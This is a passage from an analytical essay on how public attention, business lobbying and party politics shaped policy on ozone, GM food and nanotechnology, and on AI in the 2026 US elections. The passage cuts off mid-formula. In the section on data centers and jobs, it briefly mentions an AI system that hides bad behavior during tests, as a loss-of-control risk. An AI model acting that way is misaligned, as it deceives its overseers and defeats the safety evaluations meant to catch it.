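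These surveys came long after the main ozone decisions, so they don't measure what people knew in 1987. They do show that people can apply a simple image to the wrong problem. Someone who thinks of a hole in a shield may conclude that heat comes in through it. A similarly vivid image of AI, such as a robot that hates people, could spread quickly and leave the public worrying about the wrong thing.

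Still, to act usefully, people needed to understand only that some spray cans released gases, called CFCs, that damaged the ozone layer. Many American shoppers responded in the mid-1970s by buying fewer spray cans, and the US government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. Scientists didn't report the ozone hole until 1985, so the best-known image of the danger can't explain the first restrictions.

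### Experts and industry in the Montreal Protocol

The international agreement depended much more on experts, officials and companies. In March 1985, two months before the report on Antarctica, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to reduce CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 then required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and the American negotiators relied more on models of how these gases would affect ozone worldwide.

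Industry had reasons to accept limits. Only a few companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it thought the US government might otherwise restrict only American companies. That threat was more believable because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the government in 1984 to force it to regulate CFCs. DuPont was also better placed than many competitors to develop substitutes.

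The public may have contributed to this indirectly. A company that had watched customers abandon spray cans had reason to expect trouble over refrigerators too, and politicians knew that voters would probably approve of a treaty. But it is hard to say how much of DuPont's decision came from fear of losing customers and how much from its lead in substitutes.

According to *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, governments adopted four amendments in the 1990s to speed up the phase-out of ozone-destroying substances as ozone losses worsened, and by the early 2000s the amount of these substances in the atmosphere was falling. Much of this work was technical and continued after the public had turned to other subjects, as in the last stage of Downs's attention cycle.

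### GM food in Europe and the United States

GM crops carry genes that scientists have altered or moved, for example to help the plants resist insects. They became controversial in Europe just as the public was losing confidence in food regulation. In March 1996, the British government announced that mad cow disease, or BSE, had probably infected people who ate beef. Shipments of American soybeans containing GM varieties began arriving in Europe later that year.

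*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) compared the 1996 and 1999 results of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's official opinion survey. In 1999, 16,082 people aged 15 and over answered questions about whether each use of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether society should encourage it.

Four yes-or-no answers allow 16 combinations, but only three were common. Supporters saw benefits and no risk. "Risk-tolerant supporters" saw some risk but still approved. Opponents thought GM food was useless, risky and immoral, and did not want to encourage it. Gaskell called these three groups the "decided public". The next table shows how much the result changes when everyone else is included. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

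| View of GM food | Decided public, 1996 | Decided public, 1999 | Everyone, 1996 | Everyone, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| None of the three | – | – | 48% | 55% |

By 1999 most of the decided public opposed GM food, but these opponents made up only 24% of all Europeans. Across the whole public, support fell by 11 percentage points, while firm opposition rose by only four points. Many people seem to have moved from approval to doubt without becoming opponents.

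Europeans strongly supported some uses of biotechnology, including genetic testing and GM bacteria that produce medicines. Gaskell thinks the main weakness of the first GM foods was that shoppers saw no benefit in them. People accept some risk in a medicine that could save their lives, but have little reason to accept any in a tomato that keeps longer.

Supermarkets then strengthened the opposition. A small British chain, whose head was a member of Greenpeace, promised to remove GM ingredients from its products, and larger chains followed to stay competitive. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* instead reports that Marks & Spencer acted first, in March 1999, but it also describes other supermarkets following. It adds that the environmental group Friends of the Earth had campaigned to get GM food out of supermarkets. People in Gaskell's focus groups took the removals as proof that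 the food had been unsafe all along.

In the United States, meanwhile, more than half of soybeans, a quarter of corn and over 70% of cotton came from GM seed by about 2000, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. Gaskell describes the American public as "apparently untroubled". This may reflect a lack of awareness as much as approval, since most Americans polled over the following decade thought they had never eaten GM food.

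Europe and the United States also differed in ways that had little to do with public understanding. Just Food summarizes a paper by Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, who cite estimates that American biotechnology companies employed about 153,000 people in the late 1990s, compared with 39,000 in the European Union. European governments therefore had fewer jobs to protect. Lynch and Vogel also thought that BSE had opened a "political window" for opponents of new food technology, while the United States had no similar scandal. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* likewise traces the split to wider changes in how European politics dealt with risk.

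### Opposition and policy within Europe

Comparing European countries with one another removes some of these differences. In June 1999, environment ministers from five countries said they would block approvals of new GM crops until the European Union had stricter rules. Seven other countries signed a milder declaration in which they asked for proof of safety first, and three signed neither. The next table compares the countries' positions with Gaskell's figures for opposition among the decided public. The averages give each country equal weight.

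| Position in June 1999 | Countries | Range of opposition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new approvals | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | 51% to 81% | 66% |
| Require proof of safety first | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 25% to 70% | 46% |
| Neither declaration | Ireland, Portugal, United Kingdom | 44% to 53% | 47% |

Governments were more likely to block approvals where more of the public was opposed, but no single percentage separates the groups. Italy, with 51% opposed, joined the strictest group. Germany, also at 51%, and Austria, at 70%, signed the milder declaration, while Britain, at 53%, signed neither. The Eurobarometer interviews took place several months after the ministers met, so some people may have become more opposed because their government had taken a stand.

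The five countries had enough votes to stop approvals across the European Union, including in the Netherlands and Spain, where most people who had made up their minds supported GM food. The outcome depended on how many governments would block approvals and how the voting rules worked.

European GM policy also stayed strict after public alarm eased. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that the share of Europeans reluctant about GM food fell from 86% in 1999 to 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. These figures may come from differently worded questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The European Union resumed approvals in 2004 but kept much stricter rules than the United States.

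### Who took part in GM Nation?

In 2003, the British government held a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, describes its design and their evaluation. For six weeks in June and July, anyone could attend a public meeting or fill in a questionnaire. The organizers received 36,553 questionnaires and estimated that about 20,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand British adults, attended more than 600 meetings. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) gives attendance as "at least 8000".

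Most questionnaire respondents strongly opposed GM crops. According to GMWatch, a campaign group opposed to GM food, 54% never wanted farmers to grow them in Britain and only 8% were happy to eat GM food. The industry's trade body claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the responses, but McCarthy reports that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. Observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favor.

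Rowe and colleagues commissioned a representative survey that repeated the questionnaire's attitude statements, and found that people who took part in the debate were more negative than the wider public. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% of the survey's 1,363 respondents opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. About 85% thought nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health, but 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. The evaluators' full report concluded that the debate had overstated British opposition, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

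The organizers had expected this problem and set up ten discussion groups as a check, with 77 members chosen to reflect the population's main demographic groups. The organizers excluded people who already knew a lot about the controversy or had taken part in it, according to The Open University. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members read about the subject, kept diaries and talked to people they knew.

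As they learned more, their opinions became more negative and more detailed. They became more worried about the commonly discussed risks and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. They also became somewhat more willing to accept that GM technology could help medicine and developing countries.

The result is tentative because it comes from only 77 people, and no comparison group met twice without studying the subject. Coghlan quotes the organizers' finding that most members relied on secondhand reports of research, "often from interested parties", without checking them. The Cambridge review board, which could question scientists on both sides for months, had reached a more favorable verdict on recombinant DNA. Studying a technology may therefore make people more or less worried depending on how long they study it and who answers their questions.

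National opinion moved the other way during the debate. The polling firm MORI found that opposition to GM food was 50% in 1996 and 58% in 1998, when people answered a differently worded question. With the new wording, it was 56% in February 2003, 46% in June and 36% just after the debate. Support stayed at about 14%, so most people who stopped opposing GM food seem to have become neutral or unsure. The fall in opposition is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Mazur's hypothesis, although coverage had been much heavier in early 1999, and most people may not have noticed the debate.

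Concern about GM food, by contrast, seemed to increase, from 37% of respondents in 2002 to 51% in 2003. But over the same period concern also rose about radioactive waste, from 65% to 76%, and about radiation from mobile phones, from 41% to 52%. The debate was not about either of these, so changes in the questionnaire probably caused at least part of the increase for GM food. The 2002 questionnaire also used a different term for the food, "genetically engineered".

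Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate, the largest public consultation on GM crops, had only a minor influence on policy. In 2004, the government used field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife to decide which ones farmers could grow. It rejected GM beet and oilseed rape but approved one type of GM maize with conditions. The maize's developer, Bayer, then gave up on selling it in Britain because the conditions made it uneconomic, so opponents got the result they wanted.

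### Nanotechnology and balanced information

When companies began putting very small particles into sunscreens, clothes and paints in the early 2000s, many government officials expected nanotechnology to cause a controversy like the one over GM food, but it never did. Researchers studied public attitudes early, and the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, a survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries, covered nanotechnology as well as GM crops.

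In American polls between 2006 and 2009, roughly seven in ten people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Media coverage was light, and no accident made it a national story. People who had heard of it were more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers therefore proposed the "familiarity hypothesis", which predicted that support would grow as more people learned about nanotechnology.

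Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. They randomly assigned more than 1,800 Americans to two groups. One group read only a short description of nanotechnology, while the other also read balanced information about its possible benefits and risks. Both groups then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

The researchers had also measured participants' cultural outlooks on two scales: whether they favored clear social ranks or equality, and whether they thought individuals should look after themselves or society should look after everyone. Earlier research had found that people who favor both hierarchy and individualism tend to worry less about environmental and technological risks than people who favor equality and community.

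Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians had similar views of nanotechnology when they were given no extra information, but a balanced text about it divided them sharply. Hierarchical individualists became more likely to think the benefits were greater than the risks, while egalitarian communitarians became more likely to think the risks were greater. Each group apparently gave more weight to the parts of the text that fitted its values.

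The experiment found no support for the familiarity hypothesis. The earlier polls probably showed a link between awareness and support because people who like new technology are more likely to read about it. A communicator who sees that informed people agree with her can likewise wrongly assume that everyone else would agree if they knew as much.

It also gives little support to Mazur, since balanced information did not turn people in general against the technology. But participants read a short text once, in private, and gave their opinion immediately. In a real debate, people would also hear from friends, journalists and politicians, who might reduce the disagreement or make it worse. Nanotechnology never got enough attention for anyone to see which would happen.

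Governments acted on nanotechnology with little sign of public pressure. In 2003, the US Congress passed a law that funded nanotechnology research, including work on the technology's social effects. In 2009, the European Union adopted rules that require companies to label nanomaterials in cosmetics. Officials, researchers and interest groups did most of the work on these measures.

### Comparing the histories

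The next table summarizes the cases, with separate entries for GM food in Europe and the United States because their experiences were so different. Several entries are rough judgments, since pollsters did not ask the same questions about each technology.

| Case | Awareness | Knowledge | Coverage | Opinion | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Very high after 1979 | Low, with some confusion between reactors and bombs | Very heavy after the accident | From majority support to more opponents than supporters | Stricter safety rules, and no new orders after 1978 for decades |
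| Ozone layer | High by the late 1980s | A simple image and one useful fact | Heavy in the mid-1970s and late 1980s | Concerned | US spray can ban in 1978, Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| GM food, Europe | High by 1999 | Low, with 19% of Britons calling themselves well informed in 2003 | Heavy in the late 1990s | Opponents rose from 39% to 53% of the decided public | New approvals stopped for about five years |
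| GM food, US | Low | Low, since most thought they had never eaten it | Lighter | Little sign of a backlash | Widespread planting |
| Nanotechnology | Low | Low | Light | Mildly favorable or undecided | Research funding and modest rules |

The cases show no common threshold for strict policy. Public awareness was high in every case with strict policies, but it was also high for many subjects on which governments did little. Public opposition varied widely even among the five countries whose governments blocked GM crops. Knowledge was low in every case, so a strong policy response can't have required a large share of competent people. However, none of the surveys measured competent discussion, and a small group of well-informed people may have mattered a great deal.

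Another comparison makes a threshold in concern look unlikely. In the 2003 British survey, about as many people were concerned about radiation from mobile phones as about GM food. GM food had nearly disappeared from supermarkets by then, but phones kept selling, and the government mainly offered advice on how to use them. This fits Gaskell's point about benefits, because people wanted phones but saw no use for GM tomatoes. AI is more like mobile phones than GM food in this respect, because many people who worry about it also find it useful.

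### Famous cases and hidden causes

People remember technologies that caused a public dispute or led to a treaty. Suppose 40 technologies each alarm the public, and governments restrict 10 of them. If historians write mainly about those 10, alarm will seem to lead to restrictions nearly every time, even though it did so in only a quarter of cases. Nanotechnology and mobile phones help correct this impression, but a proper test would start with a list of technologies that people worried about at a particular time and track what happened to all of them.

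Public pressure is also hard to separate from the actions of companies and officials, because each influences the other. DuPont may have changed its position because it feared its customers, government or competitors. British supermarkets responded to shoppers, and their decisions then made shoppers more suspicious. The public can even influence policy on a subject that hardly anyone has heard of, if officials remember an earlier fight and act because they expect pressure, as they seem to have done with nanotechnology.

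The public influenced the outcome most clearly where people could refuse something that a company or government needed. Shoppers stopped buying spray cans, Long Island officials refused to plan an evacuation, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their shelves. None of these refusals required a technical argument. Opponents of a data center can refuse in the same way, because a developer often needs local permission to build. People worried about losing control of advanced AI have no equally obvious product to avoid or permit to oppose, so even a well-informed and worried public might find it harder to turn its concern into policy.

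## What wide attention does to policy and party politics

People who oppose a data center only have to stop one building, while people who want rules for advanced AI need a legislature to pass them. Wide attention can help both groups, because officials may respond to thousands of letters when they would ignore a few. But it also brings in parties, donors and voters with other complaints, who may want a different law or none at all.

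### Widening a conflict

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) and in a 1960 book, *The Semisovereign People*, that the result of a political fight often depends on who joins it. According to Wikisum's *The semisovereign people*, an anonymous set of notes on the book, private groups take a dispute to the legislature when they want to change the balance of power. Only the losing side has a reason to bring in anyone else.

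Suppose a five-member planning board is voting on a data center, and three members favor it. Ten neighbors who object on their own will lose, but if they get 3,000 residents to sign a petition before the next local election, one of the three may change her vote, even though the building would be just as noisy.

Drawing more people into a political conflict is risky, because the newcomers may take the other side or care about something else. Even so, Schattschneider thought private bargaining was worse for most people, because the groups that take part in it mainly represent the better-off.

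### Business power when few people are watching

Companies usually have the most influence over rules that the public ignores. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the second company's managers, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Workers may lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely takes an interest in the rules, so parties and legislatures mostly leave them alone and managers have a large say in them.

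Culpepper concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, write that companies have an advantage when an issue gets little public attention because governments need their technical knowledge and want to provide good conditions for business. Once the public is watching, a company is one of many groups trying to influence policy, and politicians worry about seeming to favor it.

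A study of lobbying supports this. According to the journal American Affairs, Mark A. Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite American companies are often ones the public cares about, so this record may be weak evidence of how they fare on obscure rules.

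Companies don't always lose when the public is watching. The next table shows five cases that Morgan and Ibsen describe.

| Conflict | What most large companies involved wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss vote on executive pay, 2013 | No new limits | 67.9% voted for limits |
| Swiss vote on foreign workers, 2014 | No new restrictions | Voters approved restrictions |
| British vote on leaving the European Union, 2016 | To remain | Voters chose to leave |
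| Swiss vote on a higher inheritance tax | No increase | Voters rejected it by a wide margin |
| European Union capital rules for banks | Looser rules | Officials loosened the rules after a campaign by German banks |

In the last two cases, companies persuaded other people that the measures would hurt them too. German banks said strict rules would make it harder for small firms to borrow, and Swiss business groups warned that the tax would drive away investment. The same approach failed in Britain, where supporters of leaving the EU dismissed such warnings as "Project Fear". AI companies could tell voters that safety rules would eliminate jobs or help China. Public attention seems to reduce business's advantage but not reverse it.

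Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that the public can pay attention to only a few issues at a time, so politicians fear voters' reactions on only those few. Voters also have to see the same news before it can push a government in any particular direction. But when companies disagree, as AI companies do about regulation, governments can play them off against each other.

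### Does policy follow opinion more closely?

Business can lose influence without voters getting what they want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested how well American states follow public opinion. They estimated public support in every state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education, health care and law enforcement. A single national poll reaches too few people in a small state to measure opinion there reliably, so Lax and Phillips used national polls to estimate how different kinds of people answer, then weighted these estimates by how many of each kind live in the state.

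The study looked at whether state policy is responsive to public opinion and whether it is congruent with it. Policy is responsive if a state becomes more likely to adopt something as support for it rises. It is congruent if it matches what the majority wants. Suppose that states where 60% of people support a policy have a 20% chance of adopting it, and states where 75% support it have a 40% chance. Policy is then responsive, but it often isn't congruent, because most of these states still lack a policy that most of their residents want.

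Lax and Phillips found that state policy was highly responsive to public opinion but matched the majority view only about half the time. Salience, term limits and how professional the legislature was were among the strongest influences on whether policy matched opinion. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study, confirmed the mismatch between policy and majority opinion with newer data but found some improvement on seven salient health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

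A lopsided majority of Americans, about eight in ten, think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. But the policies in these studies were specific enough for a researcher to check whether a state had adopted them, whereas "human control" could mean mandatory testing, a license for training large systems, or a declaration with no force. A legislator could vote for the declaration and tell voters that she had done what they asked. Attention is therefore more likely to produce a ban on a building, which voters can see for themselves, than an effective rule about how companies test AI systems.

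### Party differences on AI and climate

In partisan sorting, views on an issue come to line up with party loyalty. Climate change is the best-known American example. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans said so, according to an analysis of the polls by the sociologist Riley Dunlap.

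The parties' voters also differ on how important climate is. In 2026, according to Pew Research Center, environment and climate policy was very important to 66% of voters who supported Democratic candidates for Congress and 15% of those who supported Republicans. The next table compares that gap with several gaps on AI.

| Response | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
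| Climate and environment are "very important" to vote (Pew Research Center) | 66% | 15% | 51 |
| AI is "very important" to vote (Pew Research Center) | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| Dislike leaders who support data centers nearby (Pew Research Center) | 75% | 44% | 31 |
| Oppose a data center in their community (Talking Points Memo) | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Boston 25 News) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

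AI had only the ninth-largest gap of the 16 issues in Pew's survey. The gap is a poor measure of sorting, though, because people can agree that an issue is important and disagree completely about what to do. On abortion, for example, the gap was just six points. The last three rows are better evidence. In them, voters on both sides lean the same way, but to different degrees. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, those who disliked leaders for backing nearby data centers outnumbered those who liked them for it by about three to one.

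Neither party is widely seen as better on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Boston 25 News, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. The rest were split between the two parties. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on it.

That could change quickly, because politicians have started to take sides. Talking Points Memo reports that President Trump strongly supported data centers before the election, while many Democratic candidates campaigned against them. In the survey it describes, 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for their local Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was linked to voting Democratic even after the researchers accounted for party loyalty and ideology. Some people may have chosen a candidate because of data centers,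 while others may have adopted their candidate's opinion.

Sorting can make a law harder to pass without reducing overall support for it. If a testing law has 70% support in both parties, legislators from either party can vote for it and please most of their own voters. If two equally large parties instead support it at 95% and 45%, national support is still 70%, but half of the legislators now represent a party whose voters mostly oppose the law.

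A party that adopts an issue can also act on it alone when it wins. Democrats passed the largest American climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes. In 2025, when Republicans controlled the government, they cut much of the law's support for clean energy. Democrats had passed the law through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and rules for testing AI would probably not qualify for that procedure.

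### Issues that attach themselves to AI

Politicians tend to connect a newly prominent issue to what they already work on. *Seductive Salience*, Leicht's 2026 essay on AI politics, gives Senator Bernie Sanders as an example. Sanders has spent his career opposing corporate power, so he presents AI as a new case of it. Leicht expects voters to do something similar by blaming AI for unemployment, whatever the actual cause. Support for AI regulation would then depend more on the economy and other news than on how dangerous AI systems are.

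After winning re-election in 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia linked the risk of extinction from AI to inequality. He said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their own products could wipe people out, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The line brings the danger to a large audience but presents it as a reason to resent the rich, so listeners may conclude that the remedy is to tax them.

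Such connections can build a coalition large enough to stop a bill. Leicht writes that when industry supporters tried to prevent states from regulating AI, the opposition included Nashville musicians worried about their work and people who fear extinction. They only had to oppose the proposal. Agreeing on an alternative is harder, since a rule on copying a singer's voice does nothing to prevent loss of control over AI.

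### What the industry's money bought

Opponents of regulation organized as AI became more prominent, and so did a rival group that wanted more regulation. Both work through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures in the next table come from NDTV Profit, which used Public First's own numbers for that group's spending.

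| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Supporters of regulation thus spent at least as much as its opponents. Both sides spent far less than Elon Musk (more than $445 million) and the cryptocurrency industry's main committee ($166 million).

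The win rates are very weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance could expect about 41 victories even if its money had no effect.

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary in June. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), a committee funded mainly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores might have lost even if neither side had spent anything.

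Leading the Future won but lost some of its backing. Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation to the group after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it. Trying to remove one supporter of regulation had drawn attention to the people funding the campaign, much as Schattschneider would have expected.

Both networks mostly avoided the close races in November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays The Intercept's analysis of records up to late October, which found that the two had spent $50.7 million in the primaries but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Two explanations have been given, and both may be true. The Intercept's reporter linked the retreat to public hostility towards data centers and AI, while Leading the Future considered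 primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their views, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina was an exception. Two committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on her campaign, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her defeat doesn't show that the industry's support hurt her. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran.

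Some evidence suggests that receiving money from AI companies' super PACs could hurt a candidate. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received such money, according to Common Dreams (2026). Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, co-sponsored the poll. The question told voters where the money came from, which they may not know when they see a campaign advertisement.

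Money may matter most when it stops legislators from introducing bills, an effect that no vote records. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might never introduce one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers away from AI safety altogether (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Other politicians accepted help and ignored the donors' wishes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but Donalds later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

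### Forty-one local votes

The clearest policy results of 2026 came from local ballots on November 3. Mills reports that the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development, so the result doesn't necessarily show support for a data center. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, but it may have included votes from other dates or counted differently.

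A record of 40 out of 41 overstates how widely Americans would reject data centers, because these votes took place where someone had already proposed a site or organized against one. Some campaigns also had little opposition. Governing reports that nobody formally campaigned against an earlier local ban in California, and the developer had withdrawn from the fight months before the vote.

Still, Democrats and Republicans voted much the same way in the places that passed restrictions on data centers, according to Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford. Local ballots make this kind of agreement easier because residents can vote against a building without voting for the other party.

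### From data centers to loss of control

Local bans on data centers could affect the development of advanced AI by reducing companies' computing power, but only if enough places refused and companies could not build elsewhere. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad, so he seems to think they might move. A shortage of computing power would not force companies to test AI systems before releasing them, and a company with fewer chips might cut its safety research first.

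Policies on jobs have a similar limit. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, mentioned worker training and possible rules on layoffs, and admitted that politicians don't yet have a strong set of answers. Such measures could help workers who lose their jobs to software, but they would do nothing about a system that hides bad behavior during tests. Some proposals cover both problems. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, called for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them, and those evaluations could include tests for loss of control.

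Votes could also help indirectly, by electing people who care about more than the issue that won them the seat. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to the House of Representatives, and each had worked on a major state AI law. California's law deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, while Colorado's, as passed in 2024, mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Stricter regulation can therefore do a good deal about loss of control or almost nothing, depending on who writes it.

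Bores is the most encouraging example for people who want to turn general distrust of AI into safety law. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and WXXI News reports that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Few New Yorkers could have explained these requirements, but Bores, the legislator who supplied the details, understood them and could count on voters not to mind because they distrusted AI.

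The RAISE Act doesn't show that a loud public campaign is necessary. The governor signed it in December 2025, before opposition to data centers became a major theme of the midterms, and Bores became nationally known mainly because of the attempt to defeat him. Someone who prefers quiet negotiation could also claim the law as a success.

### What legislatures might do next

The Congress elected in November doesn't meet until January 2027, and most state legislatures also begin their sessions then. For now, the main evidence about new federal law is what politicians say they will do. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, quote Representative Greg Casar, who wants the new Democratic majority in the House to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. Representative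 Valerie Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency and technical standards, according to NDTV Profit. Foushee's standards could be relevant to loss of control, but none of the three described a law to prevent it.

Passing any AI law will be difficult. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future noted after the election, and the president can veto them. The group's opponents could therefore prevail in the House and still fail to pass a law. A bill that does pass might weaken existing protections, because the two sides disagree about whether federal rules should replace state laws such as New York's. Voters who hear that Congress has regulated AI may not know that the new law canceled a stricter one in their state.

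The same obstacles helped protect state laws when the industry wanted Congress to override them. Public attention is more effective at blocking a change than at making one, because opponents need to win at only one stage.

### The argument for settling some questions quietly

Leicht thinks advocates should avoid attracting attention to any policy that needs precision. Once an issue is salient, politicians may adopt a crude version of a good idea because it makes a better speech. That may be acceptable if the crude version is still useful, but badly designed rules for the most advanced AI systems could do harm. Leicht worries, for example, that heavy restrictions on releasing AI could lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public has less influence over them.

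Leicht treats other issues differently. Large-scale help for people who lose their jobs to AI would need strong public pressure, and job losses will probably get attention whatever advocates do. Leicht thinks advocates should prepare by giving politicians workable proposals early. For example, someone who expects a popular campaign for a tax on AI use could explain to likely supporters why a general increase in corporate taxes would be equally popular and work better.

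Leicht recommends that companies and experts compromise on safety rules and international treaties before most voters are interested, and suggests that both sides use their political money to keep politicians away from the subject for a while. Leicht admits being uneasy about delaying the public's say, but argues that elected officials are entitled to attempt a solution first and that voters can judge them on it later.

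Culpepper's research is a serious problem for this plan, because companies usually do best in private negotiation. They would know more about their AI systems than the officials would, and few journalists would be watching. Leicht replies that AI safety advocates are well funded and already have access to officials, unlike the small groups that once fought tobacco companies. Divisions between AI companies also help, since a company that wants stricter rules can tell officials when a rival's technical objection is false. But the companies might still agree on a rule that burdens none of them much.

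### The argument that political will is missing

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, gives nearly the opposite diagnosis. It argues that experts already know many useful safety measures, but governments don't require them because too few policymakers believe in the danger. Its author runs a think tank that works to persuade policymakers of that danger, and says readers should allow for this.

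The essay describes four levels of commitment. At the first, a policymaker knows that serious people see a big problem. At the second, she is convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. At the third, she pushes for safety, and at the fourth, she does so even when she has to sacrifice something. By the author's count, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people. That number had doubled roughly every five and a half months, but only about three members had reached the fourth level. If the doubling continued, every member would have discussed the subject within about 21 months, but most of them might still not act on it.

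The author also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The search probably missed some groups that discussed the danger in other words, such as "loss of control". Even so, strikingly few organizations used the standard terms in a consultation about governing AI.

Business has more contact with officials, too. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures the essay cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. This largely fits Culpepper's description of quiet politics and casts doubt on the idea that safety advocates could easily get a good deal in private.

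The essay concentrates on persuading policymakers, though it also considers it important to make inaction politically damaging through public salience. It recommends repeated conversations with the 100 to 1,000 most influential people, because a single meeting rarely changes anyone's mind. Leicht could accept most of that, but disagrees more with the essay about what to do when private persuasion fails.

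Public pressure may also be necessary after a law passes. The essay argues that officials could leave the EU's AI Act largely unenforced if nobody pays attention, and says this has already happened with the EU's social media law. An agreement that only experts know about would be especially easy to ignore.

### When is a public campaign worth the risk?

Part of the disagreement comes down to a few numbers. Let a careful safety law be worth 100, no law be worth 0, and a badly designed law do h units of harm. Suppose quiet negotiation has a probability q of producing a careful law and otherwise produces none. A public campaign has a probability p of producing some law, and a share g of such laws is careful. The campaign is the better choice if

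p × (100g − h(1 − g)) > 100q

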